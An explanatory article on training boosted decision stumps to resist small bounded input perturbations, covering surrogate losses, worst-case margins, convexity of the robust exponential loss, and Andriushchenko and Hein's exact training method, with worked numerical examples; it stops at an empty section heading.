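# Surrogate losses for adversarially robust boosting

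## What does it mean to boost a classifier against perturbed inputs?

Boosting is a machine-learning method that builds one accurate classifier out of many crude ones. The best-known boosted classifiers are sums of small decision trees. Practitioners like them because they are accurate and fairly easy to interpret, and because software such as XGBoost and LightGBM fits them efficiently. A classifier is adversarially robust if its answers stay correct even when someone shifts each input by a small, bounded amount. Most research on adversarial robustness has dealt with neural networks. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Andriushchenko and Hein found almost no results for boosted trees and set out to train such models against shifted inputs directly. Their method changes the loss function, the quantity that a boosting algorithm reduces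 as it adds trees.

### Margins and surrogate losses

In binary classification, an input x is a list of d numbers and its label y is either +1 or −1. The classifier computes a real number F(x) and predicts its sign. The margin, yF(x), is positive when the prediction is correct, and its absolute value reflects how strong the prediction is. The 0-1 loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative and 0 otherwise, so its average over a data set is the error rate.

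Minimising the error rate directly is usually impractical. The 0-1 loss is a step function, flat on both sides of zero, so a slight change in F usually doesn't change the loss, and an optimisation algorithm has no slope to follow. For a fixed collection of simple classifiers, the task is to find the weighted combination that makes the fewest training errors. Freund (2009) notes in *A more robust boosting algorithm* that this is NP-hard when no combination is free of errors (nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists). Even finding a combination whose number of errors is within a factor slightly below two of the minimum is NP-hard.

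The standard solution is to minimise a surrogate loss, which *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) describes as a loss that is not quite what one wants to minimise but is easier to work with. Surrogates are usually convex. If F is linear in its coefficients, the average of a convex surrogate is also convex in those coefficients, so a search that only moves downhill cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. For a margin m, the hinge loss of support vector machines is max(0, 1 − m), the logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)), and the exponential loss, which the boosting algorithm AdaBoost minimises, is exp(−m).

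| Margin m | 0-1 loss | Hinge | Logistic, divided by ln 2 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 3.07 | 7.39 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.89 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Once the logistic loss is rescaled, none of these surrogates falls below the 0-1 loss, so an average surrogate loss of 0.1 means at most 10% of the points are wrong. Without rescaling, the logistic loss with the natural logarithm is only 0.69 at a margin of zero, where the 0-1 loss is 1. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) scales it up for that reason when plotting the losses side by side.

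The losses differ most on badly misclassified points. At a margin of −5, the hinge loss is 6 and the scaled logistic loss is about 7, while the exponential loss is 148. The hinge loss is zero at margins of 1 or more, while the other two keep falling as the margin grows. None of the three increases with the margin, but squared error, (y − F(x))², does once the margin passes 1. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (*Additive Logistic Regression*, 2000) believe that this is why squared error did worse than monotone losses in their boosting experiments.

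### Boosting as a series of weighted problems

*The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) introduces boosting with the example of a spam filter. A rule such as "if the phrase 'buy now' occurs, predict spam" misses most spam, but it does better than guessing, and rules like it are easy to find. Such a rule is called a weak learner. The simplest weak learner in common use is the decision stump, a tree with a single split. It outputs one number if a particular coordinate of the input is below a threshold b, and another otherwise.

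A boosted ensemble is a sum of weak learners, F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_T(x), and boosting constructs it greedily. Each round adds the term that lowers the loss most, or nearly so, and leaves the earlier terms alone. With the exponential loss this step takes a convenient form. If F is the ensemble so far and f is the candidate for the next term, then

exp(−y(F(x) + f(x))) = exp(−yF(x)) · exp(−yf(x)).

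The first factor does not depend on f, so it acts as a fixed weight for each training point, known before the round begins. Choosing f then means minimising an ordinary exponential loss in which the point (x, y) has weight exp(−yF(x)). This weight is above 1 if F misclassifies the point and below 1 if F classifies it correctly, so each new learner is fitted mainly to the mistakes of its predecessors.

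AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, is this procedure for weak learners h that output only −1 or +1. The new term is αh, where α is a coefficient still to be chosen. Let the weights sum to 1, and let e be the weighted error of h, the total weight of the points it gets wrong. The weighted loss is then

(1 − e) · exp(−α) + e · exp(α),

and setting its derivative in α to zero gives α = ½ ln((1 − e)/e). A learner no better than a coin flip, with e = ½, has a coefficient of zero. The algorithm then multiplies each weight by exp(−αyh(x)) and rescales the weights so that they again sum to 1. (Friedman and colleagues print the algorithm without the factor ½ and raise only the weights of misclassified points. After rescaling the weights are identical. F doubles, which changes no prediction.)

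Five points on a line can illustrate AdaBoost. They lie at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with labels +1, +1, −1, −1 and +1, so no single stump can classify them all correctly. In round one every weight is 0.2. The best stump outputs +1 below 0.4 and −1 from there on. It misclassifies only the point at 0.9, so its weighted error is e = 0.2 and its coefficient is α = ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.693. Since exp(−0.693) ≈ ½, the update halves the weights of the four correctly classified points and doubles the weight of the fifth. After rescaling, the point at 0.9 has half of the total weight. The first stump now has a weighted error of exactly 50%, so adding more of it immediately would gain nothing. Friedman and colleagues prove that the same holds for the latest learner after every update.

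In round two, the lowest weighted error is 0.25. A stump that outputs −1 below 0.8 and +1 at or above it achieves this error, misclassifying the points at 0.1 and 0.3. A stump with its threshold at 0, which outputs +1 at every point, has the same error. The coefficient is α = ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.549.

| Point x | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label y | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Weight in round one | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
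| Margin after round one | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| Weight in round two | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Margin after round two | 0.144 | 0.144 | 1.242 | 1.242 | −0.144 |
| Weight in round three | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Round two lowers the average exponential loss from 0.8 to 0.693 (it was 1 at the start), although the ensemble still misclassifies the point at 0.9, as the first stump did alone. Under the new weights from round two, the stump that outputs +1 everywhere has an error of only 1/6, and adding it in round three with α = ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.805 makes all five margins positive. AdaBoost's guarantee on training error relies on the same steady fall in the surrogate loss.

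### The worst-case margin and the robust error

So far the training loss depends only on the values of F at the training points. Any threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.5 would have given the first stump the same outputs at those points, and so the same loss and coefficient. Where the threshold falls in that range starts to matter once inputs can move.

A perturbation set is the collection of shifts δ that an adversary may add to an input. The usual set for stumps and trees is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the size of its largest coordinate, so the adversary may move every coordinate up or down by as much as ε at once. An ℓ2 ball would instead limit the Euclidean length of the shift. On a line, the ℓ∞ ball around x is the interval from x − ε to x + ε. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, Andriushchenko and Hein use radii such as 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST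 and 8/255 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The label stays fixed, on the assumption that a shift this small does not change what the input is.

The worst-case margin of a point is the smallest margin the adversary can bring about:

min yF(x + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

If a point's smallest margin over all allowed shifts is positive, no allowed shift changes the prediction. If it is zero or negative, some shift defeats the classifier, and the point counts towards the robust error, which is the share of points that fail this way. Equivalently, one can find the smallest shift that makes each point fail and count the points where its norm is at most ε. Because both definitions cover every allowed shift, an attack that finds no harmful shift does not prove that the point is safe, and an error rate measured with such attacks is only a lower bound on the robust error.

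The first stump, multiplied by its coefficient, outputs 0.693 below its threshold and −0.693 from there on. If the threshold is at 0.32, the stump correctly classifies the point at 0.3, which has label +1, with a margin of 0.693. If ε is 0.05, the adversary can move that point as far as 0.35, where the output is −0.693, so the worst-case margin is −0.693 and the point is misclassified. The point at 0.9 is misclassified even without a perturbation, so the robust error is two in five, while the ordinary error is one in five. Moving the threshold to 0.40 prevents the adversary from changing the classification of the point at 0.3 and lowers the robust error to one in five, but the ordinary exponential loss does not change. The margin at 0.3 also stays at 0.693, because it measures the size of the output and not the distance to the threshold.

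Well-placed thresholds cannot protect every point if ε is too large. The three-stump ensemble, with its working thresholds at 0.4 and 0.8, has a robust error of zero at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.15, it fails on four of the five points, and no other classifier could protect all five. An adversary can move the points at 0.3 and 0.5, which have opposite labels, to 0.4, where any prediction is wrong for one of them.

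To train against such an adversary, one takes the largest loss over all allowed shifts of each training point and chooses F to minimise the sum of these losses. For the exponential loss, this largest loss is called the robust exponential loss. Procedures that attempt this minimisation by approximating the largest loss at each step are commonly called *adversarial training*. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) sets up the problem in the same way for classifiers in general, with a penalty whenever a point can be pushed into the opposite class and a surrogate that takes the supremum of a loss over an ε-ball.

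In the older boosting literature, "robust" usually means resistant to wrong labels and outliers. AdaBoost handles these poorly because a mislabelled point tends to end up with a large negative margin, and its weight exp(−yF(x)) then grows without limit. Freund points out that the corresponding weights for the logistic loss never exceed 1, but also that Long and Servedio had proved in 2008 that random label noise can defeat any booster based on a convex loss of the usual kind. His own algorithm, RobustBoost, therefore uses a non-convex loss that reduces the weight of badly misclassified points. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, dispute that convexity is to blame. On Long and Servedio's data, their booster, which also minimises a convex loss, fails with linear separators but learns the optimal predictor at any noise level with decision trees. Mazuelas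 and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, even allow an adversary to flip the labels of chosen training points. The ε-ball adversary instead moves the inputs and leaves the labels alone, so protection against flipped labels need not help against it. RobustBoost's loss, for example, depends on the training data only through the margins yF(x), so it takes the same value whether the stump's threshold is at 0.32 or at 0.40.

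## How does a convex loss bound the robust error?

The robust exponential loss does change when the first stump's threshold moves from 0.32 to 0.40, because it depends on F throughout the ball around each training point. Its link to the robust error takes two short steps. Write G(x, y) for the worst-case margin. The exponential loss falls as the margin grows, so the shift with the smallest margin is also the shift with the largest loss:

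max exp(−yF(x + δ)) = exp(−G(x, y)).

This step works for any loss that never increases with the margin, and Andriushchenko and Hein state their results for any convex, strictly decreasing loss. The step fails for squared error. If the adversary can produce margins from 1 to 3, the squared error is zero at the worst-case margin of 1 and largest at a margin of 3, where it is (1 − 3)² = 4. Maximizing the loss would then select a shift that makes a correct prediction stronger.

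The second step compares exp(−G) with the robust 0-1 loss, which is 1 if G is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. In the first case exp(−G) is at least 1, and in the second it is still positive, so it never falls below the robust 0-1 loss. Averaging over n training points gives

robust error ≤ (1/n) · Σ exp(−G(xᵢ, yᵢ)).

Each point that fails adds at least 1 to the sum, so if the sum is below 1, no training point fails. Here are the numbers for the five points on a line with ε = 0.05.

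| Ensemble | Average exponential loss | Average robust exponential loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stump, threshold 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.4 |
| One stump, threshold 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Three stumps, thresholds 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |

The bound is loose. A value of 1.10 is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1, and the three-stump ensemble has a bound of 0.52 although its robust error is 0. But the bound still falls in the right order, and it separates the two thresholds that the ordinary loss cannot separate.

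If G is too hard to compute, a smaller number can replace it, because the loss can only grow and the inequality still holds. The inequality may fail with a larger number, such as the margin at a shift found by an attack, which a better attack might lower further. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) bounds the adversarial training loss of neural networks by a quadratic function of the change in the network's outputs, but evaluates the bound at a shift found by an attack, so the bound does not certify robustness.

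### The robust loss is still convex

A bound is of little use for training unless an algorithm can minimise it. In each round, boosting has to choose a coordinate j, a threshold b and two output values for the new stump. Following Andriushchenko and Hein, let the stump output w_l below the threshold and w_l + w_r from the threshold on. Hold j and b fixed and consider a single perturbed input z = x + δ. The margin of the enlarged ensemble at z is

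yF(z) + y·w_l + y·w_r·1[z_j ≥ b],

where the last factor is 1 if z_j is at least b and 0 otherwise. The term yF(z) is a known number, and the rest is linear in the pair u = (w_l, w_r). A convex loss of a linear function is convex, so the loss at z, call it L_z(u), is convex in u.

The robust loss is the largest L_z(u) over all z in the ball, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. To see why, take two pairs u and v and a number λ between 0 and 1. For every z,

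L_z(λu + (1 − λ)v) ≤ λ·L_z(u) + (1 − λ)·L_z(v) ≤ λ·max L(u) + (1 − λ)·max L(v),

where each maximum runs over the ball. The right-hand side does not depend on z, so the inequality also holds for the z that makes the left-hand side largest. Adding up the losses of all training points preserves convexity.

Andriushchenko and Hein prove this slightly differently in their Lemma 1, using the facts that the minimum of several linear functions is concave and that a decreasing convex function of a concave function is convex. They treat the contribution of the older learners as a constant, while the argument above allows it to vary with z, which matters when an older stump splits the same coordinate as the new one.

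Suppose a point at 0.3 has label +1, the ensemble is empty and the threshold is at 0.32. With ε = 0.05, the adversary can move the point to either side of the threshold, so the robust loss is the larger of exp(−w_l), the loss below the threshold, and exp(−w_l − w_r), the loss above it. If w_r is positive, the adversary keeps the point below the threshold and the loss does not depend on w_r. If w_r is negative, the adversary moves the point above the threshold and the loss rises as w_r falls. The robust loss has a kink at w_r = 0 but no false minimum.

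The loss is convex in the outputs but not in the threshold b. If the outputs stay fixed and b increases from 0.32 to 0.40, the loss at this point stays constant until b passes 0.35, the farthest position the adversary can reach, and then jumps. A training algorithm therefore has to try candidate thresholds one at a time and solve a convex problem for each.

The same proof covers a tree whose splits are fixed, where u is the vector of its leaf values. It also justifies shrinkage, the common practice of adding only a fraction α of each new learner to the ensemble. Setting u to zero leaves the ensemble unchanged, and by convexity the loss at αu is at most α times the loss at u plus (1 − α) times the loss at zero. Therefore, if adding the full learner lowers the robust loss, adding any positive fraction of it does too.

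### Why the weights no longer separate

For any single shift δ, the exponential loss of F + f is still a weight from F times a factor from f, as in ordinary boosting:

exp(−y(F + f)(x + δ)) = exp(−yF(x + δ)) · exp(−yf(x + δ)).

But the robust loss is the maximum of this product over δ, and the δ that maximises the product need not maximise either factor, so the worst shift for F + f may differ from the worst shift for F alone.

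For example, consider a point with label +1 whose first coordinate is 0.5, and let ε be 0.2, so that the adversary can move that coordinate anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The ensemble F has two stumps. One votes +1 when the coordinate is at least 0.4 and −1 otherwise, and the other votes +1 wherever the adversary moves the point. The adversary minimizes F by moving the coordinate below 0.4, where the votes cancel and F = 0, so the point should have weight exp(0) = 1.

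Let the candidate f be α times a stump that votes +1 below 0.6 and −1 from 0.6 upward, with α ≥ 0. The margin of F + f is α if the coordinate is below 0.4, 2 + α in the middle, and 2 − α from 0.6 upward. If α is less than 1, the adversary moves the point below 0.4, where the factor from F is 1. If α is greater than 1, the adversary moves it to 0.6 or above, where the factor from F is exp(−2) ≈ 0.135. The weight of the point therefore depends on the learner that the algorithm has yet to choose.

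### The term-by-term bound

One way to get a product back is to give up the exact maximum. Let the adversary attack each weak learner separately, with a different shift for each if that does more damage. This can only strengthen the attack, so

G(x, y) ≥ B(x, y), where B(x, y) = Σ min y·f_t(x + δ),

with one minimum for each learner f_t. Taking the exponential of −B gives an upper bound on the robust exponential loss, and this upper bound is a product with one factor per learner. Adding f to the ensemble multiplies it by the largest value of exp(−yf(x + δ)). The other factors make up the weight exp(−B(x, y)), which does not depend on f, so each round is again a weighted problem with known weights.

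For learners that vote −1 or +1, the repair brings back AdaBoost almost unchanged. Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022) develop such a version, PRAdaBoost, in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*. At each training point, αh contributes a factor exp(−α) if the learner h votes correctly under every allowed shift, and exp(α) if some shift makes it wrong. With weights that sum to 1, the robust error e of h is the total weight of the points where some shift makes it wrong. The weighted loss is then the same as AdaBoost's, with e in place of the ordinary error, so the best coefficient is again α = ½ ln((1 − e)/e). PRAdaBoost chooses h to make e small, stops if e exceeds ½, and otherwise multiplies each weight by its factor before the next round.

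The price of the bound is visible in the three stumps from the example, each now with coefficient 1.

| Position of the first coordinate | 0.3 to below 0.4 | 0.4 to below 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump voting +1 from 0.4 upward | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Stump voting +1 below 0.6 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Stump that the adversary cannot flip | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At its original position, 0.5, the point has a margin of 3. The adversary can flip either of the two stumps that split the first coordinate, but not both, because the coordinate would have to be below 0.4 and at least 0.6 at once. The worst-case margin is therefore 1, and the point is robust. The term-by-term bound treats both stumps as flipped and gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the certified error counts the point as a failure. The exponential loss is 0.050 for the ordinary margin, 0.368 for the worst-case margin and 2.718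 for the bound.

The gap also affects which learner the algorithm selects. If the second stump has coefficient α, the exact robust loss at this point is lowest at α = 1, but the term-by-term bound is exp(α), which is lowest at α = 0. An algorithm that minimised the bound on this point alone would therefore leave the stump out.

The bound is exact whenever a single shift is worst for every learner. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, this holds for stumps that split different coordinates, because the adversary can move each coordinate by up to ε independently of the others. It also holds for stumps on one coordinate whose outputs, multiplied by y, all increase or all decrease along it, because the same end of the interval is then worst for all of them. Under ℓ2 perturbations, moving one coordinate reduces how far the others can move. Suppose ε is 0.2 and flipping each of two stumps takes a shift of 0.15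 on its own coordinate. Flipping both takes a shift of length about 0.21, so the adversary can flip only one, but the bound is computed as if both were flipped.

Andriushchenko and Hein measured the gap on eight two-class datasets, using stumps because their exact worst case can be computed efficiently, whereas for tree ensembles the problem is NP-hard. With ordinary training, the exact and the bounded robust error agreed on five datasets and differed by about two percentage points on the rest; on cod-rna, for instance, they were 42.8% and 44.9%. When the stumps were trained on the bound itself, the two errors agreed on seven datasets and differed only on MNIST 1 versus 5, at 3.3% and 3.7%. The example suggests this result, since minimising the bound discourages pairs of stumps that the adversary can flip only one at a time. When the stumps were trained on the exact robust loss instead, the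 largest difference was 0.7 points, on images of sandals and sneakers. For stumps, then, the bound is close to the exact robust error in practice, even though one can construct points on which it is very loose.

### Linear classifiers and the dual norm

For a linear classifier F(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products w_k·x_k, the worst-case margin has a closed form. Each product involves its own coordinate, so the adversary can attack all of them at once. Moving coordinate k by ε in the harmful direction costs ε|w_k|, and the total is

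G(x, y) = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For a ball in another norm, the dual norm of w takes the place of ‖w‖₁. The dual norm is the largest value of ⟨w, δ⟩ over shifts δ of size at most 1, and for ℓ2 perturbations it is the Euclidean length of w.

The penalty grows with the number of coordinates even when ε is fixed. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 0.25, the adversary can lower the margin by 1.96. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression to separate the digits 3 and 7. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% under the worst ℓ∞ shift of 0.25.

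Training it against this adversary means minimising the average of

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(⟨w, x⟩ + b))),

where b is now a constant offset. (Goodfellow and colleagues print the formula with y multiplying the penalty as well, which would reward the adversary's shift on points with label −1.) This resembles ℓ1 regularisation, or weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. But here the penalty sits inside the loss. For a point with a large enough margin the logistic loss is almost flat, and the penalty hardly matters there, while weight decay charges the same amount whatever the margins are. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the two strengths are not interchangeable. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well for their neural networks on MNIST, but a weight decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%.

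With the exponential loss, the penalty becomes a factor exp(ε‖w‖₁) that is the same for every training point. The relative weights of the points are therefore what they would be without an adversary. Taking the logarithm of the average loss turns robust training into

minimise ln(average exponential loss) + ε‖w‖₁,

which is ordinary ℓ1 regularisation, applied to the logarithm of the loss.

Support vector machines allow an exact equivalence too, under a different adversary. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let the adversary shift all the training points but limit the sum of the sizes of the shifts to a budget c. If no linear classifier separates the data, the largest total hinge loss that the adversary can cause is

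Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + b)) + c‖w‖,

with ‖w‖ the dual of the norm that measures the shifts. This is the objective of a norm-regularised support vector machine. At a misclassified point, the hinge loss rises by ‖w‖ for each unit of shift in the worst direction, so the adversary can spend the whole budget there and add c‖w‖. Dividing the budget among several points never adds more. The assumption about the data guarantees that every w misclassifies at least one point. On separable data, all margins could lie so far above 1 that the adversary causes no loss at all, although c‖w‖ is positive.

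The equivalence fails for the ε-ball adversary, which has a separate budget for each point. Each point with a margin below 1 adds ε‖w‖ to the total hinge loss, and a point with a margin above 1 + ε‖w‖ adds nothing, so the penalty depends on how many points are hard to classify. Xu and colleagues regard separate budgets as overly conservative because they allow worst-case shifts at many points at once. In a later corrigendum to their 2020 paper *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama summarise the equivalence as if it held for a ball around each point, which is not what the theorem assumes. Their analysis uses the dual-norm formula for ℓ2 shifts and weight vectors of length 1. The worst-case margin is then y⟨w, x⟩ − ε, and the robust error is the share of points with a margin of at most ε.

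### Why a large vote margin does not protect the input

A boosted ensemble F(x) = Σ α_t·h_t(x) is also linear, but in the votes h_t(x) rather than the input. If an adversary could change every vote by up to ρ, the worst-case margin would be yF(x) − ρ‖α‖₁ by the dual-norm formula, so the point would be safe as long as its normalised margin, yF(x)/‖α‖₁, exceeded ρ. The ℓ1 margin of the ensemble is the smallest normalised margin in the training set.

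AdaBoost tends to make this quantity large. *AdaBoost and robust one-bit compressed sensing* (2021) reviews results showing that, with very small steps and many rounds, AdaBoost converges to a combination with the largest possible ℓ1 margin. *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (2008) attributes the large margins to coordinate descent, AdaBoost's way of adjusting one coefficient at a time, because the exponential loss alone does not explain them. Scaling up the coefficients of any combination that classifies every training point correctly drives the loss to zero, whatever its normalised margin.

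Such an ensemble can still fail under a small shift of the input, because a stump's vote jumps by 2 as soon as the input crosses its threshold. Take 100 stumps with equal coefficients and thresholds spread from 0.31 to 0.34, each voting +1 below its threshold and −1 at or above it. A point at 0.3 with label +1 receives every vote, so its normalised margin is 1, the highest possible value. Increasing the input by 0.04 reverses all 100 votes. For a classifier that is linear in the input, by contrast, the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is |F(x)|/‖w‖₁, so a larger margin does mean a larger distance for a given w.

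Andriushchenko and Hein found that ordinary training can give stumps little protection against an adversary. Their normally trained stumps misclassified 2.4% of test images when distinguishing sandals from sneakers, but at ε = 0.1 an adversary could cause errors on all of the images. On breast-cancer data, an adversary with ε = 0.3 could raise the error rate from 2.9% to 98.5%.

The robust exponential loss evaluates the votes at the inputs the adversary can reach. If the loss at a point is below 1, no input within ε of that point is misclassified. A loss much closer to zero does not imply that the decision boundary is any farther away, because multiplying F by ten lowers the loss at such a point without moving the boundary.

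## When can the robust loss be minimised exactly?

To minimise the robust loss exactly, an algorithm must compute the true worst-case margin of every training point and how each possible new weak learner would change it. For a linear classifier, the dual-norm formula gives both. In slides on their 2019 work, Andriushchenko and Hein describe linear classifiers as the only earlier case where exact certification and training were possible. They extended this to boosted stumps when the adversary's shifts lie in an ℓ∞ ball.

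### The worst-case margin, one coordinate at a time

If g_k is the sum of all the stumps that split coordinate k, the ensemble is F(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). Because the ℓ∞ ball limits each coordinate separately, the adversary can minimise each term on its own:

G(x, y) = Σ min y·g_k(x_k + δ_k), with one minimum over |δ_k| ≤ ε for each coordinate k.

This sum is exact because it groups stumps by coordinate, so the adversary must choose one position for all the stumps on a coordinate, whereas the term-by-term bound treats each stump separately.

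The remaining problems are one-dimensional. The function g_k is constant except for jumps at its thresholds, and only the thresholds between x_k − ε and x_k + ε matter. The algorithm sorts these thresholds, then moves through the interval from its left end, adding y times the jump at each threshold and recording the lowest running total.

Suppose a point has label +1 and coordinate 0.5, and ε is 0.2. Three stumps have thresholds within ε of that coordinate, at 0.35, 0.45 and 0.60, where their outputs jump by −0.5, +0.9 and −0.8.

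| Position of the coordinate | 0.30 to below 0.35 | 0.35 to below 0.45 | 0.45 to below 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of the jumps | 0 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The margin is lowest between 0.35 and 0.45. If the margin at the left end is 0.8 when all other coordinates take their worst values, the worst-case margin is 0.3, so the point is robust. The term-by-term bound includes both downward jumps but leaves out the upward one between them, which gives 0.8 − 1.3 = −0.5.

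For T stumps, sorting takes O(T log T) steps, and the method then needs only a single pass. Andriushchenko and Hein timed it against a general-purpose mixed-integer solver, which also finds the exact answer. On the 271,617 test points of cod-rna, a biological dataset, with an ensemble of 16 stumps, the solver took six and a half minutes and the sorting method took 69 milliseconds. The smallest speed-up across their eight datasets was 45-fold.

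The same routine finds the smallest shift that changes the predicted class at a given point. As the radius grows, the worst-case margin can change only when another threshold falls within the radius, so the margin takes at most T + 1 values. Andriushchenko and Hein try the corresponding radii in ascending order and stop at the first one that changes the prediction, which takes O(T² log T) steps. A binary search over the same radii would need far fewer trials, because the worst-case margin never rises as the radius grows.

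A conference reviewer of Andriushchenko and Hein's paper attributed the tractability to each stump depending on one coordinate and to the use of the ℓ∞ norm. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves that, even for stumps, exact certification is NP-complete under the ℓp norm for every finite p.

### One boosting update

To add a stump, the algorithm first fixes a coordinate j and a threshold b and looks for the best pair of outputs, w_l and w_l + w_r. For each training point it computes two numbers from the existing ensemble. Let m_l be the lowest margin the adversary can reach while keeping coordinate j below b, and m_r the lowest with that coordinate at or above b. The other coordinates are at their worst in both cases. With the new stump in place, the worst-case margin is

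min(m_l + y·w_l, m_r + y·(w_l + w_r)).

If the adversary can reach only one side of b, the term for the other side drops out. Otherwise the adversary picks the side with the lower total, which depends on the jump w_r. For the point in the table and b = 0.5, m_l is 0.3 and m_r is 0.4, so the adversary stays below b when w_r is above −0.1 and crosses it when w_r is lower.

Under the exponential loss, the point's robust loss is the larger of

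exp(−m_l) · exp(−y·w_l) and exp(−m_r) · exp(−y·(w_l + w_r)).

So using two weights per point restores the separation into weights and new learner, which fails with a single weight. In the example, the two weights are 0.741 and 0.670. Both depend on the new stump's threshold but not on its outputs.

The sum of these losses over the training points is convex in w_l and w_r, as the convexity lemma guarantees. Andriushchenko and Hein minimise it by coordinate descent, which adjusts one of the two numbers while holding the other fixed. When w_r is fixed, so is the adversary's choice at every point, because w_l shifts the margin equally on both sides of the threshold. Each point then contributes a constant times exp(−y·w_l). If P is the sum of these constants over the points with label +1 and N the sum over those with label −1, the total is

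P · exp(−w_l) + N · exp(w_l),

and its minimum is at w_l = ½ ln(P/N). AdaBoost's coefficient has the same form, with 1 − e and e in place of P and N.

There is no such formula for w_r, because the adversary switches sides at a different value of w_r for each point. But the loss is convex in w_r, so its slope never decreases and bisection can find the minimum. The algorithm checks the sign of the slope at the midpoint of an interval, discards the half that cannot contain the minimum, and repeats.

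If changing w_l alone or w_r alone cannot lower the robust loss, the pair is the overall minimum. This does not hold for every convex function, because coordinate descent can get stuck at a kink where only changing both coordinates at once would lower the function. Here, every kink comes from an adversary switching sides. The switch depends only on w_r, and at the switch both sides have the same loss and therefore the same slope in w_l.

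The loss has no finite minimiser when all the points on one side of the threshold have the same label, because it keeps falling as the output on that side grows. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore clip both outputs to the range from −1 to 1, a limit they chose using validation data. They found that clipping is also a useful regulariser. However, when the adversary can move points across the threshold, the two outputs interact, so the clipped solution may not be the best one within the allowed range.

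### The search for a threshold

For each training point, the algorithm tries two candidates for the threshold b, one just below x_j − ε and one just above x_j + ε. If the threshold is inside a point's interval, the adversary can choose which side of it the point falls on. Moving the threshold just past the end of the interval prevents this. If several neighbouring candidates tie for the lowest loss, the algorithm uses the middle of their range.

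These candidates are enough on a coordinate that no earlier stump splits. If an earlier stump splits it, the loss can also change as b passes that stump's threshold, because only a new stump placed exactly there can cancel part of the old one exactly. An exhaustive search would therefore also try the existing thresholds, which are not on Andriushchenko and Hein's list.

For the five points on a line, with ε = 0.05, the best candidate thresholds in the first round are tied, one just above 0.35 and the other just below 0.45, so the method sets the threshold midway between them at 0.40. The stump outputs 1, the largest value allowed, below the threshold and −0.347 above it. Its average robust exponential loss is 0.71, compared with 0.80 at the same threshold for AdaBoost's stump, which must have equal and opposite outputs. The second round adds a stump with a threshold at 0.80, which outputs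 −0.327 below it and 1 above it. The loss falls to 0.51, and all five worst-case margins are positive.

After finding the best threshold and outputs for one coordinate, the algorithm repeats the search for the others and adds the stump with the lowest robust loss. With n training points, there are up to 2n candidate thresholds per coordinate. Each threshold requires m_l and m_r for all n points, which takes up to T log T time per point, so the total is O(n² T log T) per coordinate. The T log T factor is an overestimate, because one sort per point can be reused for every threshold, but the n² factor is a problem in practice. On cod-rna, Andriushchenko and Hein trained on about 47,600 points, which means up to 4.5 billion point-threshold pairs for each of the eight coordinates. Another reviewer of Andriushchenko and Hein warned that quadratic running time could rule the method out for huge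 datasets.

### The best next stump and the best ensemble

Each update finds the best stump to add to the current ensemble, but repeating this need not produce the best ensemble of a given size. In the five-point example, choosing all four outputs together, with the same two thresholds and the same limit on the outputs, lowers the average robust loss from 0.51 to 0.49. This joint problem is still convex. Choosing all the thresholds together is much harder, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of stumps.

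Exact training also relies on having only two classes. For K classes, Andriushchenko and Hein train one ensemble per class to separate it from the rest, and predict the class whose ensemble has the highest output. Certification remains exact because the difference between two sums of stumps is also a sum of stumps, and K − 1 such comparisons are enough to determine whether a point is robust. In training, however, the same shift affects all K losses, and the largest value of a sum of K exponentials does not split up by coordinate. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore let the adversary choose a different shift for each loss and minimise the resulting upper bound. They write that it is unclear how to minimise the original loss exactly.

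### Robust stumps on eight datasets

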